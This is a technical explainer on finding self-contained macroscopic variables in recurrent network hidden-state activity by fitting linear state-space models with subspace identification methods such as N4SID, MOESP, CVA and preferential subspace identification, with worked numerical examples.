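# Finding Self-Contained Macroscopic Variables in Recurrent Network Activity with Linear State-Space Models

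## Recurrent networks, their activity and coarse descriptions of it

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries the activations of its units forward from each step to the next. These activations hold whatever the network retains of its inputs so far. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition and machine translation, and as the memory of programs that play games or steer simulated robots. A trained network can have hundreds or thousands of activations, which are hard for a person to interpret individually. Researchers therefore look for a few coarse quantities, computed from all the activations, whose future values can be predicted from their own past values. One approach is to fit a linear state-space model, in which a small unobserved vector evolves by matrix multiplication and generates the recorded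 activity, and then to search the fitted model for quantities that can be predicted just as well without the detailed activity.

### The update rule

Write $h(t)$ for the vector of all activations at step $t$, the *hidden state*, and $u(t)$ for the input at that step. The network is then a function $f$ that produces the next hidden state:

$$h(t+1) = f(h(t), u(t))$$

Training adjusts the weights inside $f$. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and only $h$ changes. The past affects future activity only through $h(t)$, so two runs that reach the same hidden state and then receive the same inputs will have identical activity from then on.

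In the oldest form of the rule, each unit adds up weighted inputs and weighted activations and squashes the total with a bounded function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Every step overwrites the whole hidden state, and networks of this kind are hard to train on sequences where something early matters much later. The common remedy is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents as a streamlined and faster relative of an older gated design, the LSTM. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give its equations. With the time labels shifted to match the rule above, they are

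$$z = \sigma(W_z u(t) + U_z h(t)), \qquad r = \sigma(W_r u(t) + U_r h(t))$$

$$\tilde h = \tanh(W u(t) + U(r \odot h(t))), \qquad h(t+1) = (1-z)\odot h(t) + z \odot \tilde h$$

where $\sigma$ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde h$ is a candidate for the new hidden state, and the update gate $z$ sets how far each unit moves towards it. Take a unit at 0.8 whose candidate value is −0.2. With $z = 0.1$ it moves to 0.70 and keeps most of its memory; with $z = 0.9$ it drops to −0.10. The reset gate $r$ acts earlier, on the candidate. When it is near zero, the unit computes its candidate as if the current input were the first in the sequence. Because the gates themselves depend on $h(t)$, the rule is nonlinear, and any linear model of a GRU's activity is an approximation.

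The networks that Chung and colleagues trained were small, with 46 GRU units for music and 227 for speech. Recurrence has since returned in much larger systems, including many recent language models that combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which use every earlier token. The recurrent layers update a state of fixed size as each token arrives, according to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026). In the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 layers are of this kind, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). The attention layers also store information for every past token, so the update rule above, which is exact for a purely recurrent network, describes only part of a hybrid one.

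### Agents and their trajectories

A network is an *agent* when its outputs are actions that change its next inputs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained a GRU to navigate mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step it received only the 3 × 3 patch of cells around its position and chose one of four moves. The move determined the next patch, which helped determine the next hidden state and so the next move. An agent's *environment* is everything outside the network that supplies its inputs and responds to its actions.

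Researchers study a network like this by recording its hidden state at every step. The sequence from one run or episode is a *trajectory*, and on disk it is simply a table with a row for each step and a column for each unit. Here are the first rows from an invented network of three units that receives no input:

| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
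| 2 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.49 |

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) recorded 64 activations per step from agents in six simulated worlds, ranging in complexity from a pendulum to a two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. They froze each agent's weights at regular intervals during training and ran ten test episodes each time, for a total of 50,400 episodes. Half the agents contained a GRU, and the other half had no memory from step to step.

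Such tables can be quite orderly. When Li and colleagues had trained agents solve the same maze or game level repeatedly without erasing the hidden state between attempts, its trajectory typically settled into a closed loop. This happened in agents with the plain recurrent rule, with GRUs and with Mamba, a newer recurrent design. In the loops the researchers checked more closely, the hidden state returned after one circuit to within roughly $10^{-5}$ of its starting point.

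### Macroscopic variables

Activity that follows a closed loop can be tracked with far fewer numbers than a full list of activations, and the purpose of a coarse description is to achieve this kind of reduction. Let $X(t)$ be the recorded hidden state, one row of the table. A *macroscopic variable* $Y(t)$ is a quantity computed from $X(t)$ that has fewer dimensions, and its number of dimensions, $m$, is its *scale*. The simplest example is the average of all the activations, which has scale 1. A weighted sum is more flexible because it can give units large, zero or negative weights. Several weighted sums together make a variable of larger scale. All of these variables can be written as $Y = LX$, where $L$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each dimension of $Y$.

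Anyone can write down endlessly many such matrices. Which of them yield a variable with a law of its own?

A galaxy shows the difference. Its full state consists of the position and momentum of every star, and gravity makes each star's motion depend on all the others. Yet the total momentum of an isolated galaxy never changes, because the pulls between any two stars cancel in the sum. Average position is nearly as simple, since it drifts in a straight line at a speed fixed by the total momentum and the total mass. Somebody who knows these two quantities today can forecast them for any later date without knowing where a single star is. Now take an arbitrary summary, say the combined momentum of the stars with odd catalogue numbers. The even-numbered stars pull on that group, the strength of the pull depends on where everything is, and the summary does not contain that information. Most summaries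 are like this one. (The galaxy is a slightly flattering example, because total momentum predicts itself by staying constant. The variables of interest in a network change over time.)

The three-unit network above has the same contrast built into it. Its rule is $h(t+1) = A\,h(t)$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 & -0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of units 1 and 2 in successive rows of the table is 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51. Each value is 0.8 times the one before, regardless of unit 3's activity, because unit 3 raises unit 1 by exactly as much as it lowers unit 2. Two other weighted sums of this network's units also shrink by a fixed factor, but their weights are less simple. The average of all three units is 0.67, 0.50, 0.41, 0.33, which does not shrink by a fixed factor.

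Without inputs or noise, the average can also be predicted from its own past, but this takes its last three values. The next average is 1.5 times the latest value, minus 0.51 times the one before, minus 0.04 times the one before that. Applied to the first three averages, this rule gives 0.33, which is the correct fourth value. Any weighted sum of activations in a noiseless linear network of three units follows a rule of this kind. When something unpredictable enters at every step, as when a network receives changing inputs, knowing the separate activations improves forecasts of the average but not of the sum of units 1 and 2. A variable like this sum is *self-contained*, meaning that the history of the full activity adds nothing to what the variable's own history already predicts.

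Self-contained variables could be useful for interpretability research, which tries to explain what trained networks compute from their internal activity, because an analyst could follow and forecast such a variable without reading every unit. Studies of small networks suggest that hidden-state dynamics can provide much of such an explanation. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) explains how networks switch between modes of output by describing slow regions where trajectories linger and "kick-zones" that trigger the jumps between them. A variable can be self-contained yet irrelevant to the network's task, and only experiments can show whether a given one is relevant.

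### Regression, stationarity and autoregression

Testing for self-containment means comparing predictions, and the basic tool is linear regression. It predicts a target vector $p$ as a matrix times a predictor vector $q$, and whatever the prediction misses is the *residual*. The best matrix depends only on covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ collects this number for every pair. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, write the regression matrix and the covariance of the residual as

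$$B = \Sigma(p,q)\,\Sigma(q)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma(p\,|\,q) = \Sigma(p) - \Sigma(p,q)\,\Sigma(q)^{-1}\,\Sigma(p,q)^{\mathsf T}$$

Suppose each unit of the three-unit network now receives independent noise of variance 1 at every step. In the long run, the sum of units 1 and 2 has variance 5.556, and its covariance with its own next value is 4.444. Regressing the next value on the current one therefore gives a coefficient of 4.444/5.556 = 0.8 and a residual variance of 5.556 − 4.444²/5.556 = 2.00. A regression on all three activations also leaves 2.00, so knowing the individual activations does not improve the prediction. Regressing the average on its own last value leaves a residual variance of 0.402, while regressing it on all three activations leaves 0.333. Adding older values of the average lowers the 0.402 only slightly and cannot bring it down to 0.333.

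These calculations assume that the activity is *stationary*, meaning that its means, variances and the covariances between values a given number of steps apart stay the same throughout the recording. If they change, a regression that pools early and late steps fits one set of coefficients to different relationships. Activity is unlikely to be stationary while an agent is still exploring a new maze, and more likely to be once the agent has settled into a routine. The relationships can be nonlinear even when the activity is stationary.

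Regressing the whole hidden state on its own recent past gives the *vector autoregressive model*,

$$X(t) = A_1 X(t-1) + \dots + A_p X(t-p) + \varepsilon(t)$$

where $p$ now stands for the number of past steps included and $\varepsilon(t)$ is the part that the past does not predict. The noisy three-unit network is exactly such a model with $p = 1$. Size is the difficulty in practice. For 64 units and five past steps the matrices contain 20,480 coefficients, all of which the analyst has to estimate from the recordings, and this is one reason to prefer state-space models, which pass the past through a smaller vector.

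### Why principal components do not answer the question

Most people who want to reduce a wide table to a few columns first try *principal component analysis*, or PCA. It finds the weighted sum of the columns with the largest variance, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. It then finds the weighted sum with the largest variance among those with weights at right angles to the first set, and so on. PCA is quick and useful for plotting. Li and colleagues used it to display their loops, but they measured closure in the full hidden state because a path can look closed in a projection when it isn't.

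PCA ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them at one moment, ignoring how the activity evolves. Randomly shuffling the rows of a trajectory destroys the dynamics but leaves the covariance matrix of the columns, and therefore every principal component, unchanged. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) makes this objection to PCA and several related methods, which treat different time steps as independent samples. Pigozzi and Levin chose their own measure partly to avoid the same defect in other instantaneous statistics.

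In the noisy three-unit network, the first principal component weights the units by 0.78, 0.21 and 0.59 and captures about 54% of the variance, more than any other single direction. It is not self-contained, because its next value depends on unit 3 in a way that its present value does not determine. It lies about 46 degrees from the direction of the sum of units 1 and 2, so an analyst who kept only this component would lose the simple law that the sum follows.

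Trained networks may not have one dominant direction. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026), the first two principal components of a recurrent model's hidden state explained 33.0% of its variance. In the same work, a two-number summary trained with its own quadratic rule for the next step captured the coarse pattern of transitions between states. However, it recovered the local direction of change much less well than the full hidden state did, with a cosine similarity of 0.401 versus 0.942.

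## Linear state-space models and how subspace identification fits them

A linear state-space model condenses a network's past activity into a short vector, the *latent state*, and predicts future activity from that vector alone. Engineers have long used such models to control machinery whose physics is too complicated to write down. Van Overschee and De Moor (1996), in *Subspace Identification for Linear Systems*, describe a glass-tube production line where a controller based on a fitted model halved the variance of the tubes' diameter.

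### The two equations

The model has one equation for how the latent state changes and one for how it produces the recorded activity:

$$z(t+1) = A\,z(t) + w(t), \qquad X(t) = C\,z(t) + v(t)$$

Here $X(t)$ is the recorded hidden state, a vector of $n$ activations, now with each unit's mean subtracted. The latent state $z(t)$ has $r$ entries, where $r$ is the *model order*. (These are unrelated to the gates $z$ and $r$ in the GRU equations.) The recording doesn't include $z$, so the analyst has to infer it from $X$.

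The $r \times r$ matrix $A$ maps the latent state from one step to the next. The $n \times r$ matrix $C$ maps the latent state to activations, and each column of $C$ gives the weight of one latent entry in every unit's activation. The noise vectors $w$ and $v$ have mean zero and are uncorrelated across steps. The covariance matrix of $w$ is $Q$, that of $v$ is $R$, and $S$ contains the covariances between $w$ and $v$ at the same step.

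A trained network often runs without any randomness, so the noise in the model stands for changing inputs, activity that does not fit into $r$ dimensions, and the error of treating a nonlinear rule as linear. These need not behave like real noise. For example, an input that repeats every ten steps is correlated from one step to the next, so the fitted $A$ may include the input's rhythm.

The noisy three-unit network discussed earlier is the special case in which the latent state is the hidden state itself, $C$ is the identity matrix and $v$ is zero.

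### Coordinates and eigenvalues

Suppose two analysts fit the same recording. One obtains a latent state $z$ and the other obtains $z' = Tz$, where $T$ is some invertible matrix. The second analyst's matrices are then

$$A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad C' = CT^{-1}$$

and both models make identical forecasts of every activation. No amount of data could decide between them. A single entry of $A$, or a single latent dimension, therefore has no meaning by itself, and it is a mistake to plot "latent dimension 3" and look for its role in the network without first fixing the coordinates by some further rule.

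The eigenvalues of $A$ are the same for both analysts. Each real eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a direction along which $A$ multiplies the latent state by $\lambda$ at every step. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, activity along that direction decays with a half-life of $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$ steps. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs $\rho(\cos\theta \pm i\sin\theta)$, and each pair has a plane in which the latent state rotates by the angle $\theta$ and shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at every step.

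| Eigenvalue | Behaviour without new noise |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Decays smoothly, half gone after 6.6 steps |
| 0.5 | Decays smoothly, half gone after 1 step |
| −0.5 | Flips sign at each step and halves in size |
| 0.904 ± 0.294i | Rotates once every 20 steps, shrinking to 36% per turn |

The three-unit network has eigenvalues 0.8, about 0.765 and about −0.065. The first is the factor by which the sum of units 1 and 2 shrinks at each time step, so here an eigenvalue of the model corresponds directly to a self-contained variable. When every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, the model is *stable*, meaning that disturbances die out, and the activity can be stationary.

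### The innovations form and the Kalman gain

Noise enters the model in two places, but an analyst who sees only $X$ meets a single kind of surprise. Let $\hat z(t)$ be the best linear guess of the latent state from all activity before step $t$. The *innovation* $\varepsilon(t) = X(t) - C\hat z(t)$ is the part of the present observation that the past does not predict. Barnett and Seth (2015), in *Granger causality for state space models*, rewrite the model in terms of these two quantities:

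$$\hat z(t+1) = A\,\hat z(t) + K\,\varepsilon(t), \qquad X(t) = C\,\hat z(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

This is the *innovations form*. The matrix $K$, the *Kalman gain*, sets how far a surprise in each unit shifts the guess about each latent entry. To compute it, one first finds the covariance matrix $P$ of the error $z(t) - \hat z(t)$, which solves the Riccati equation

$$P = APA^{\mathsf T} + Q - (APC^{\mathsf T} + S)(CPC^{\mathsf T} + R)^{-1}(APC^{\mathsf T} + S)^{\mathsf T}$$

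The covariance of the innovations is then $\Sigma = CPC^{\mathsf T} + R$, and the gain is $K = (APC^{\mathsf T} + S)\Sigma^{-1}$. Standard numerical libraries solve the Riccati equation for $P$ quickly, even though $P$ appears on both sides.

The gain determines how much a forecast error changes the forecast of each mode. In a small example, a recorded unit is the sum of two independent modes, each with variance 1. The slow mode keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives noise of variance 0.19, while the fast mode keeps 0.5 and receives noise of variance 0.75. Solving the Riccati equation gives a gain of 0.30 for the slow mode and 0.33 for the fast one. If the unit comes out 1.0 higher than forecast, the analyst raises the forecast of the slow mode's next value by 0.30 and that of the fast mode by 0.33. The gain splits the correction between the modes because the recording does not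 show which one caused the error.

The innovation variance in this example is 1.005. If we could observe the two modes separately, the error variance would be 0.19 + 0.75 = 0.94. Observing only their sum therefore adds 0.065 to the error variance.

### Why state-space models suit coarse variables

The search for macroscopic variables keeps asking the same thing about one weighted sum after another: how well does $Y = LX$ predict itself? For a state-space model the answer is easy to set up, because substituting the second equation gives

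$$Y(t) = LC\,z(t) + L\,v(t)$$

with the same latent state and the same $A$. A projection of a state-space process is again a state-space process, of order $r$ or lower. Its innovations form differs from that of $X$, since $Y$ gives the analyst less to go on, but one more Riccati equation supplies it. Nobody has to return to the recordings and fit a new model for each candidate $L$.

Autoregressive models lack this property. The two modes above, recorded separately, follow an autoregressive model with one past step, but their sum requires infinitely many. The exact coefficients for predicting the sum from its successive past values are 0.634, 0.036, 0.027, 0.021 and so on, with each from the third onward 0.766 times the one before. A state-space model describes the same sum exactly with two latent dimensions.

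In this example, cutting the rule off after one step would raise the error variance from 1.005 to 1.02. In a test for self-containment, even this 1.5% increase could be mistaken for a real dependence on the detailed activity.

Filtering or downsampling the data, or adding measurement noise, makes the problem worse. Barnett and Seth simulated two variables, one of which influenced the other, smoothed both with filters of increasing length, and generated 10,000 series of 1,000 steps for each filter. The number of past steps the autoregressive models needed rose roughly in line with the filter's length, and faster than the order of the state-space models. As the filters lengthened, the state-space estimates of the influence also lost accuracy and statistical power more slowly than the autoregressive estimates.

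State-space models also have fewer parameters. Barnett and Seth count $2rn$ free parameters, excluding the noise covariance. For 64 units and order 10, that is 1,280, a sixteenth of what the autoregression with five past steps needed.

### Recovering two decay factors by hand

Now suppose an analyst has the sum of the two modes but knows nothing about how it arose. From a very long recording the analyst computes autocovariances, meaning the average product of the value at one step and the value $k$ steps later. In theory these equal $0.9^k + 0.5^k$, because each mode has unit variance and decays by its own factor:

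| Lag $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance $s(k)$ | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.7186 | 0.6217 |

Arrange them in a matrix whose entries are constant along each diagonal running from lower left to upper right. Mathematicians call this a *Hankel matrix*:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.06 & 0.854 \\ 1.06 & 0.854 & 0.7186 \\ 0.854 & 0.7186 & 0.6217 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left 2 × 2 block has determinant 1.4 × 0.854 − 1.06² = 0.072. This is not zero, so the first two rows are independent and the rank is at least 2. The third row equals 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. In the first column, for example, 1.4 × 1.06 − 0.45 × 1.4 = 1.484 − 0.63 = 0.854. The rank is therefore exactly 2, and two latent dimensions are enough.

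The analyst does not need to guess the numbers 1.4 and 0.45. If the autocovariances obey a rule $s(k+2) = a\,s(k+1) + b\,s(k)$, the first four of them give two equations:

$$0.854 = 1.06\,a + 1.4\,b, \qquad 0.7186 = 0.854\,a + 1.06\,b$$

The solution is $a = 1.4$ and $b = -0.45$, so $s(k+2) = 1.4\,s(k+1) - 0.45\,s(k)$. A mode that decays by a factor $\lambda$ fits this rule only if $\lambda^2 = 1.4\lambda - 0.45$. That equation factors as $(\lambda - 0.9)(\lambda - 0.5) = 0$, so its roots are the two original decay factors, 0.9 and 0.5.

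In matrix terms, the calculation finds the $A$ that turns the first two rows of $H$ into the second and third rows:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.45 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix looks different from the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, but it has the same eigenvalues because both represent the same model in different coordinates.

For any model of order $r$, a Hankel matrix of covariances has rank at most $r$. The covariance between $X(t+k)$ and $X(t)$ is $CA^{k-1}G$, where $G$ is the covariance of $z(t+1)$ with $X(t)$. The Hankel matrix is therefore the product of a tall matrix, which stacks $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, and a wide matrix with only $r$ rows. Measurement noise that is independent from step to step does not change $H$, because it affects only the lag-0 autocovariance, which does not appear in $H$. In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to the recording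 would raise the lag-0 autocovariance from 2 to 3 and leave $H$ unchanged.

### The general algorithm

Ho and Kalman published an algorithm based on this reasoning in 1966. In real recordings, the autocovariances contain sampling error, so no row is an exact combination of the others, and there are many units instead of one. Modern *subspace identification* methods work more directly on the data. The following steps are for recordings without measured inputs.

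**Stack the data.** Choose a number $p$ of past steps and, for simplicity, the same number of future steps. For a single unit with values $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and $p = 2$, the two data matrices are

$$X_{\text{past}} = \begin{pmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & s_2 & \cdots \\ s_1 & s_2 & s_3 & \cdots \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_{\text{future}} = \begin{pmatrix} s_2 & s_3 & s_4 & \cdots \\ s_3 & s_4 & s_5 & \cdots \end{pmatrix}$$

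Each column describes one moment. The upper matrix entries on the left hold what came before that moment, and those on the right hold what followed. For a network, a whole hidden state replaces each $s$, giving a *block* Hankel matrix with $np$ rows.

**Project the future on the past.** This is the linear regression introduced earlier, applied to all future steps at once:

$$B = X_{\text{future}}X_{\text{past}}^{\mathsf T}\,(X_{\text{past}}X_{\text{past}}^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

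The product $B X_{\text{past}}$ contains the best linear forecast of the next $p$ steps at each time step. If a model of order $r$ generated the data, $r$ numbers are enough to summarize all the information in the past about the future, so $B$ should have rank close to $r$. The match is only approximate because a finite window leaves out the older past, whose effect fades as $p$ grows.

**Take the singular value decomposition.** This factorisation writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns of rank 1 and gives each pattern a non-negative *singular value* for its strength. After multiplying $B$ by two weighting matrices, the analyst computes

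$$W_1 B\,W_2 = U D V^{\mathsf T}$$

keeps the $r$ largest singular values on the diagonal of $D$, and throws the others away. *Fast Randomized Subspace System Identification for Large I/O Data* (2023) spells out the assumption behind the cut: the discarded part is noise, negligible next to the system's own contribution.

**Recover the latent states.** Write $D_r$ and $V_r$ for the parts kept. The latent state at a given moment is a fixed linear function of the stacked past at that moment:

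$$\hat z(t) = D_r^{1/2}\,V_r^{\mathsf T}\,W_2^{-1}\,x_{\text{past}}(t)$$

Subspace identification estimates the latent states from the data alone, before the model's matrices are known. A Kalman filter, which tracks a latent state from noisy observations, normally needs those matrices first to produce the same estimates. Van Overschee and De Moor (1995) treat this as the central observation of the field in *A Unifying Theorem for Three Subspace System Identification Algorithms*.

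Once the latent states are estimated, ordinary regression gives the model's matrices. Regressing $X(t)$ on $\hat z(t)$ gives $C$, and the residuals are the innovations, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. Regressing $\hat z(t+1)$ on $\hat z(t)$ and the innovations gives $A$ and $K$. An analyst who prefers the original two-equation form can estimate $Q$, $R$ and $S$ from the covariances of the two sets of residuals.

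Subspace identification needs no starting guess and no iterative search. If the model includes measured inputs to the network, the projection must first remove the effect of future inputs. The theory then assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with the noise. This assumption generally fails when the network controls an agent whose actions affect its next inputs, and the fit is then biased.

### N4SID, MOESP and canonical variate analysis

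Software packages usually offer three versions of the algorithm: N4SID ("numerical algorithms for subspace state space system identification"), MOESP ("multivariable output-error state space") and *canonical variate analysis* (CVA). They were developed separately and in different notation, but Van Overschee and De Moor proved that all three decompose the same projection and differ at this stage only in the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$.

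He, Ziemann and colleagues (2025) list the weights for each method in *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods*. In N4SID, $W_1$ is the identity matrix and $W_2$ is the square root of the covariance matrix of the past. MOESP uses the same weights but first removes the influence of future inputs from the past, so the two methods are identical when there are no measured inputs. CVA uses the same $W_2$ as MOESP but sets $W_1$ to the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the future, which rescales future activity to have equal variance in all directions.

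That last change affects which hidden states are kept. With the N4SID weights, the retained patterns are those that reduce the total squared forecast error most, so a few units with large swings can dominate the choice. The singular values in CVA are correlations between combinations of past values and combinations of future values, so multiplying one unit's activity by 100 leaves them unchanged. CVA is therefore more likely to keep a direction with small but very predictable activity, although it can also favor directions whose activity is so small that they hardly affect anything.

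The sum of two modes shows the difference. With two past and two future steps, the singular values are:

| Matrix | Larger | Smaller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hankel matrix of autocovariances | 2.22 | 0.032 | 69 |
| N4SID or MOESP weights | 1.25 | 0.040 | 31 |
| CVA weights | 0.705 | 0.050 | 14 |

All three rows contain two nonzero values because the process has order 2. The weights strongly affect how easily an analyst would notice the smaller value.

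The methods also differ after the decomposition. N4SID and CVA recover latent states and regress on them, as described above. MOESP computes $A$ from the tall matrix that stacks $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on. As in the hand calculation, it uses the fact that each block is the one above it times $A$. He and colleagues find no settled answer on which approach gives better models. The best weights are also an open question, according to *Bridging the Prediction Error Method and Subspace Identification* (2025). CVA has the lowest variance of the available choices when the measured inputs are white noise, but nobody has proved that it is the best possible.

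### Choosing the order

In theory, the order equals the number of nonzero singular values. But Van Overschee and De Moor point out that in practice all the singular values are nonzero whenever the recording is finite or the system is nonlinear. A GRU is nonlinear, and any recording of it is finite. Its activity need not have a true finite order, so choosing the order $r$ means deciding how accurate the approximation must be.

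The usual way to choose the model order is to plot the singular values and look for a gap, which *Bridging the Prediction Error Method and Subspace Identification* describes as common but somewhat crude. Barnett and Seth automate this by finding the steepest drop in the squared singular values. They found that their method was less erratic from one simulated series to the next than several published alternatives, though they were not sure it always found the smallest adequate order. Information criteria instead score each order by how well the model fits, minus a penalty for each parameter.

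Choosing the order can be hard even with only two modes. In the CVA row of the table, the weaker correlation is 0.050. When a true correlation is zero, its estimate from $N$ data points is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, which is also 0.05 for a recording of 400 steps. In such a recording the second mode is practically indistinguishable from noise, and the analyst would probably choose order 1. Longer windows help, because the weaker correlation rises towards 0.12 as $p$ grows, but every extra step adds $n$ rows to the stacked past and so more coefficients to estimate. Barnett and Seth remark that little is known about the best window lengths. They set both windows to the number of past steps that an information criterion selects for an autoregressive model of the same data.

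For work on trained networks, it is sensible to fit models of several orders and compare their forecasts on held-out trajectories. If a conclusion about a macroscopic variable holds at order 8 but not at orders 7 and 9, it is probably an artifact of the chosen order.

### Unstable estimates

Even when the activity is stationary, the estimated $A$ can have an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more. An eigenvalue of only 1.02 makes a disturbance grow sevenfold in 100 steps. A model with such an eigenvalue has no finite long-run covariance, so formulas that rely on stationarity do not apply to it.

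Recurrent networks make an unstable fit more likely than one might expect. The trained agents of Li and colleagues settled into closed loops, and a linear model can keep a noiseless loop going only with eigenvalues of magnitude exactly 1. Any estimation error may push those magnitudes above 1.

An analyst can repair an unstable model after the fact, but this sometimes costs a lot of accuracy. Di Natale, Zakwan and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Linear Subspace Identification*, instead wrote $A$ as a formula that yields a stable matrix whatever numbers go into it, and then adjusted those numbers by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. They compared their program, SIMBa, with established methods on 50 random stable systems with five latent dimensions, three inputs and three outputs, using 300 steps of training data for each system. They divided each method's squared error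 by the lowest error that any method achieved on the same system:

| Method | Median relative error | Stable model available |
|---|---|---|
| SIMBa | 1.02 | Yes |
| PARSIM-K | 1.04 | No |
| CVA | 1.30 | Yes |
| MOESP | 1.34 | Yes |
| N4SID | 1.42 | Yes |

PARSIM-K is a newer subspace method that keeps future inputs from influencing earlier outputs in the fitted equations. SIMBa needs more computing time to achieve its advantage, and it failed outright on one of the 50 systems because gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. These systems were also far smaller than a typical hidden state. A practical compromise, which the program supports, is to fit a subspace model first and start SIMBa from it.

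### Short episodes

Agents produce many short episodes instead of one long one. An analyst can combine them by building the data matrices for each episode separately and placing them side by side. This ensures that no column contains data from two episodes, which matters because the end of one episode does not cause the beginning of the next.

The amount of data required is easy to underestimate. An episode of $T$ steps yields $T - 2p + 1$ columns, so with $p = 10$, a 50-step episode gives 31. For a network of 64 units, the stacked past has 640 rows, and the regression needs at least as many columns for the matrix inverse to exist. That takes 21 such episodes, and a fit with barely enough columns would reproduce its training data perfectly but forecast badly.

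He et al. proved that once the recording exceeds a threshold, which grows with the number of stacked variables, the error in the fitted matrices shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Their proof covers one long trajectory from a truly linear system with Gaussian noise, so it gives a best case for a trained network.

Reducing 64 units to ten principal components before the fit would cut the stacked past to 100 rows. This reduction is often necessary, but, as described earlier, it can discard a variable that follows a simple law.

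### Directions the data never excite

Some failures do not go away with more data. If the three-unit network starts at (1, −1, 0) and runs without noise or inputs, its next two hidden states are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.4, 0.35). The sum of units 1 and 2 stays at zero however long the network runs, so the recording contains no information about the sum's decay factor. Adding 0.1 times the sum to the updates of both units would change that factor from 0.8 to 1.0 without changing the recording.

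Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, worked out how far this problem extends. For a given starting state and given input channels, they define the *visible subspace* as the smallest subspace that contains the starting state and the directions in which inputs push, and that the dynamics never leave. They proved that a sufficiently varied input uniquely determines the dynamics inside this subspace, even if the rest of the system remains unknown. If the system has $n$ dimensions and $k$ of them are visible, then $n(n-k)$ numbers in $A$ can take any value. For the run that started at (1, −1, 0), $n$ is 3 and $k$ is 2, which leaves three free numbers.

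They then tested four fitting methods, including MOESP, on 270 simulated systems with ten dimensions, of which between five and ten were visible. Each method received one trajectory of length 80. Without measurement noise, the three methods that solve equations directly, including MOESP, recovered the visible part almost exactly, but their error for the full system stayed well above zero whenever part of it was hidden. A linear model trained by gradient descent had larger errors for both the visible part and the full system. Noise raised the errors of the direct methods, but they still recovered the visible part more accurately than the full system.

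The starting state made a large difference. Among systems whose inputs often could not reach every direction, full recovery was possible in 27% of cases when about a quarter of the starting state's entries were nonzero, and in 100% when all of them were. A fitting program usually gives no warning when it has filled in the hidden part arbitrarily. It returns one of the many matrices that fit the data, and its forecasts look excellent but fail when the system starts from a new state.

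In a trained network, a macroscopic variable that lies within the directions the hidden state visits can be recovered without knowing the rest. But an agent that repeats one maze in a closed loop visits very few directions, and a recording of the loop alone cannot show how the hidden state would return after being perturbed. Using different mazes, varied inputs and small random changes to the initial hidden state lets a fit determine more. Ulusarslan and colleagues show that combining several experiments narrows the possible systems to those consistent with all of them.

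### Favouring directions that predict an output

Ordinary subspace identification finds states that forecast the recorded activity, but most of that activity may have little to do with the output of interest. *Preferential subspace identification* instead prioritizes states that predict a chosen output. For a recurrent agent, that output might be its score for each possible action. Omid Sani and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 for brain recordings, and their code page, *(I)PSID*, also offers a version that handles measured inputs.

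The method first projects the future of the chosen output onto past activity and takes the singular value decomposition of the result to find latent dimensions that predict the output. It then projects the activity that these dimensions leave unexplained onto past activity to obtain the other latent dimensions. *Identifying behavioral links to neural dynamics of multifiber photometry recordings* separates latent dimensions in the same way in mice, with social behaviour as the output.

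A good prediction of the output does not guarantee a meaningful $A$. In *Targeted Neural Dynamical Modeling*, Hurwitz, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied the method to motor cortex recordings from a monkey moving a handle towards one of eight targets. With three latent dimensions, two of them reserved for behaviour, the model explained about 82% of the variance in hand position on new trials. But the part of $A$ that should have described the behaviour-related dynamics was almost the identity matrix, which copies the latent state unchanged from one step to the next. Its eigenvalues were 1.01 ± 0.0016i. At 10 milliseconds per step, that is one rotation in about 40 seconds, while the monkey reached its target in roughly 0.6 seconds.

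Hurwitz and colleagues then shuffled the neural data to destroy its relationship with behaviour and fitted the model again. The eigenvalues of $A$ were 1.01 ± 0.0015i when the data were shuffled across trials, and 1.016 and 1.018 when they were shuffled in time. Predictions of the hand's movement became much worse, as expected, but $A$ hardly changed, so the dynamics of the neurons did not produce this matrix.

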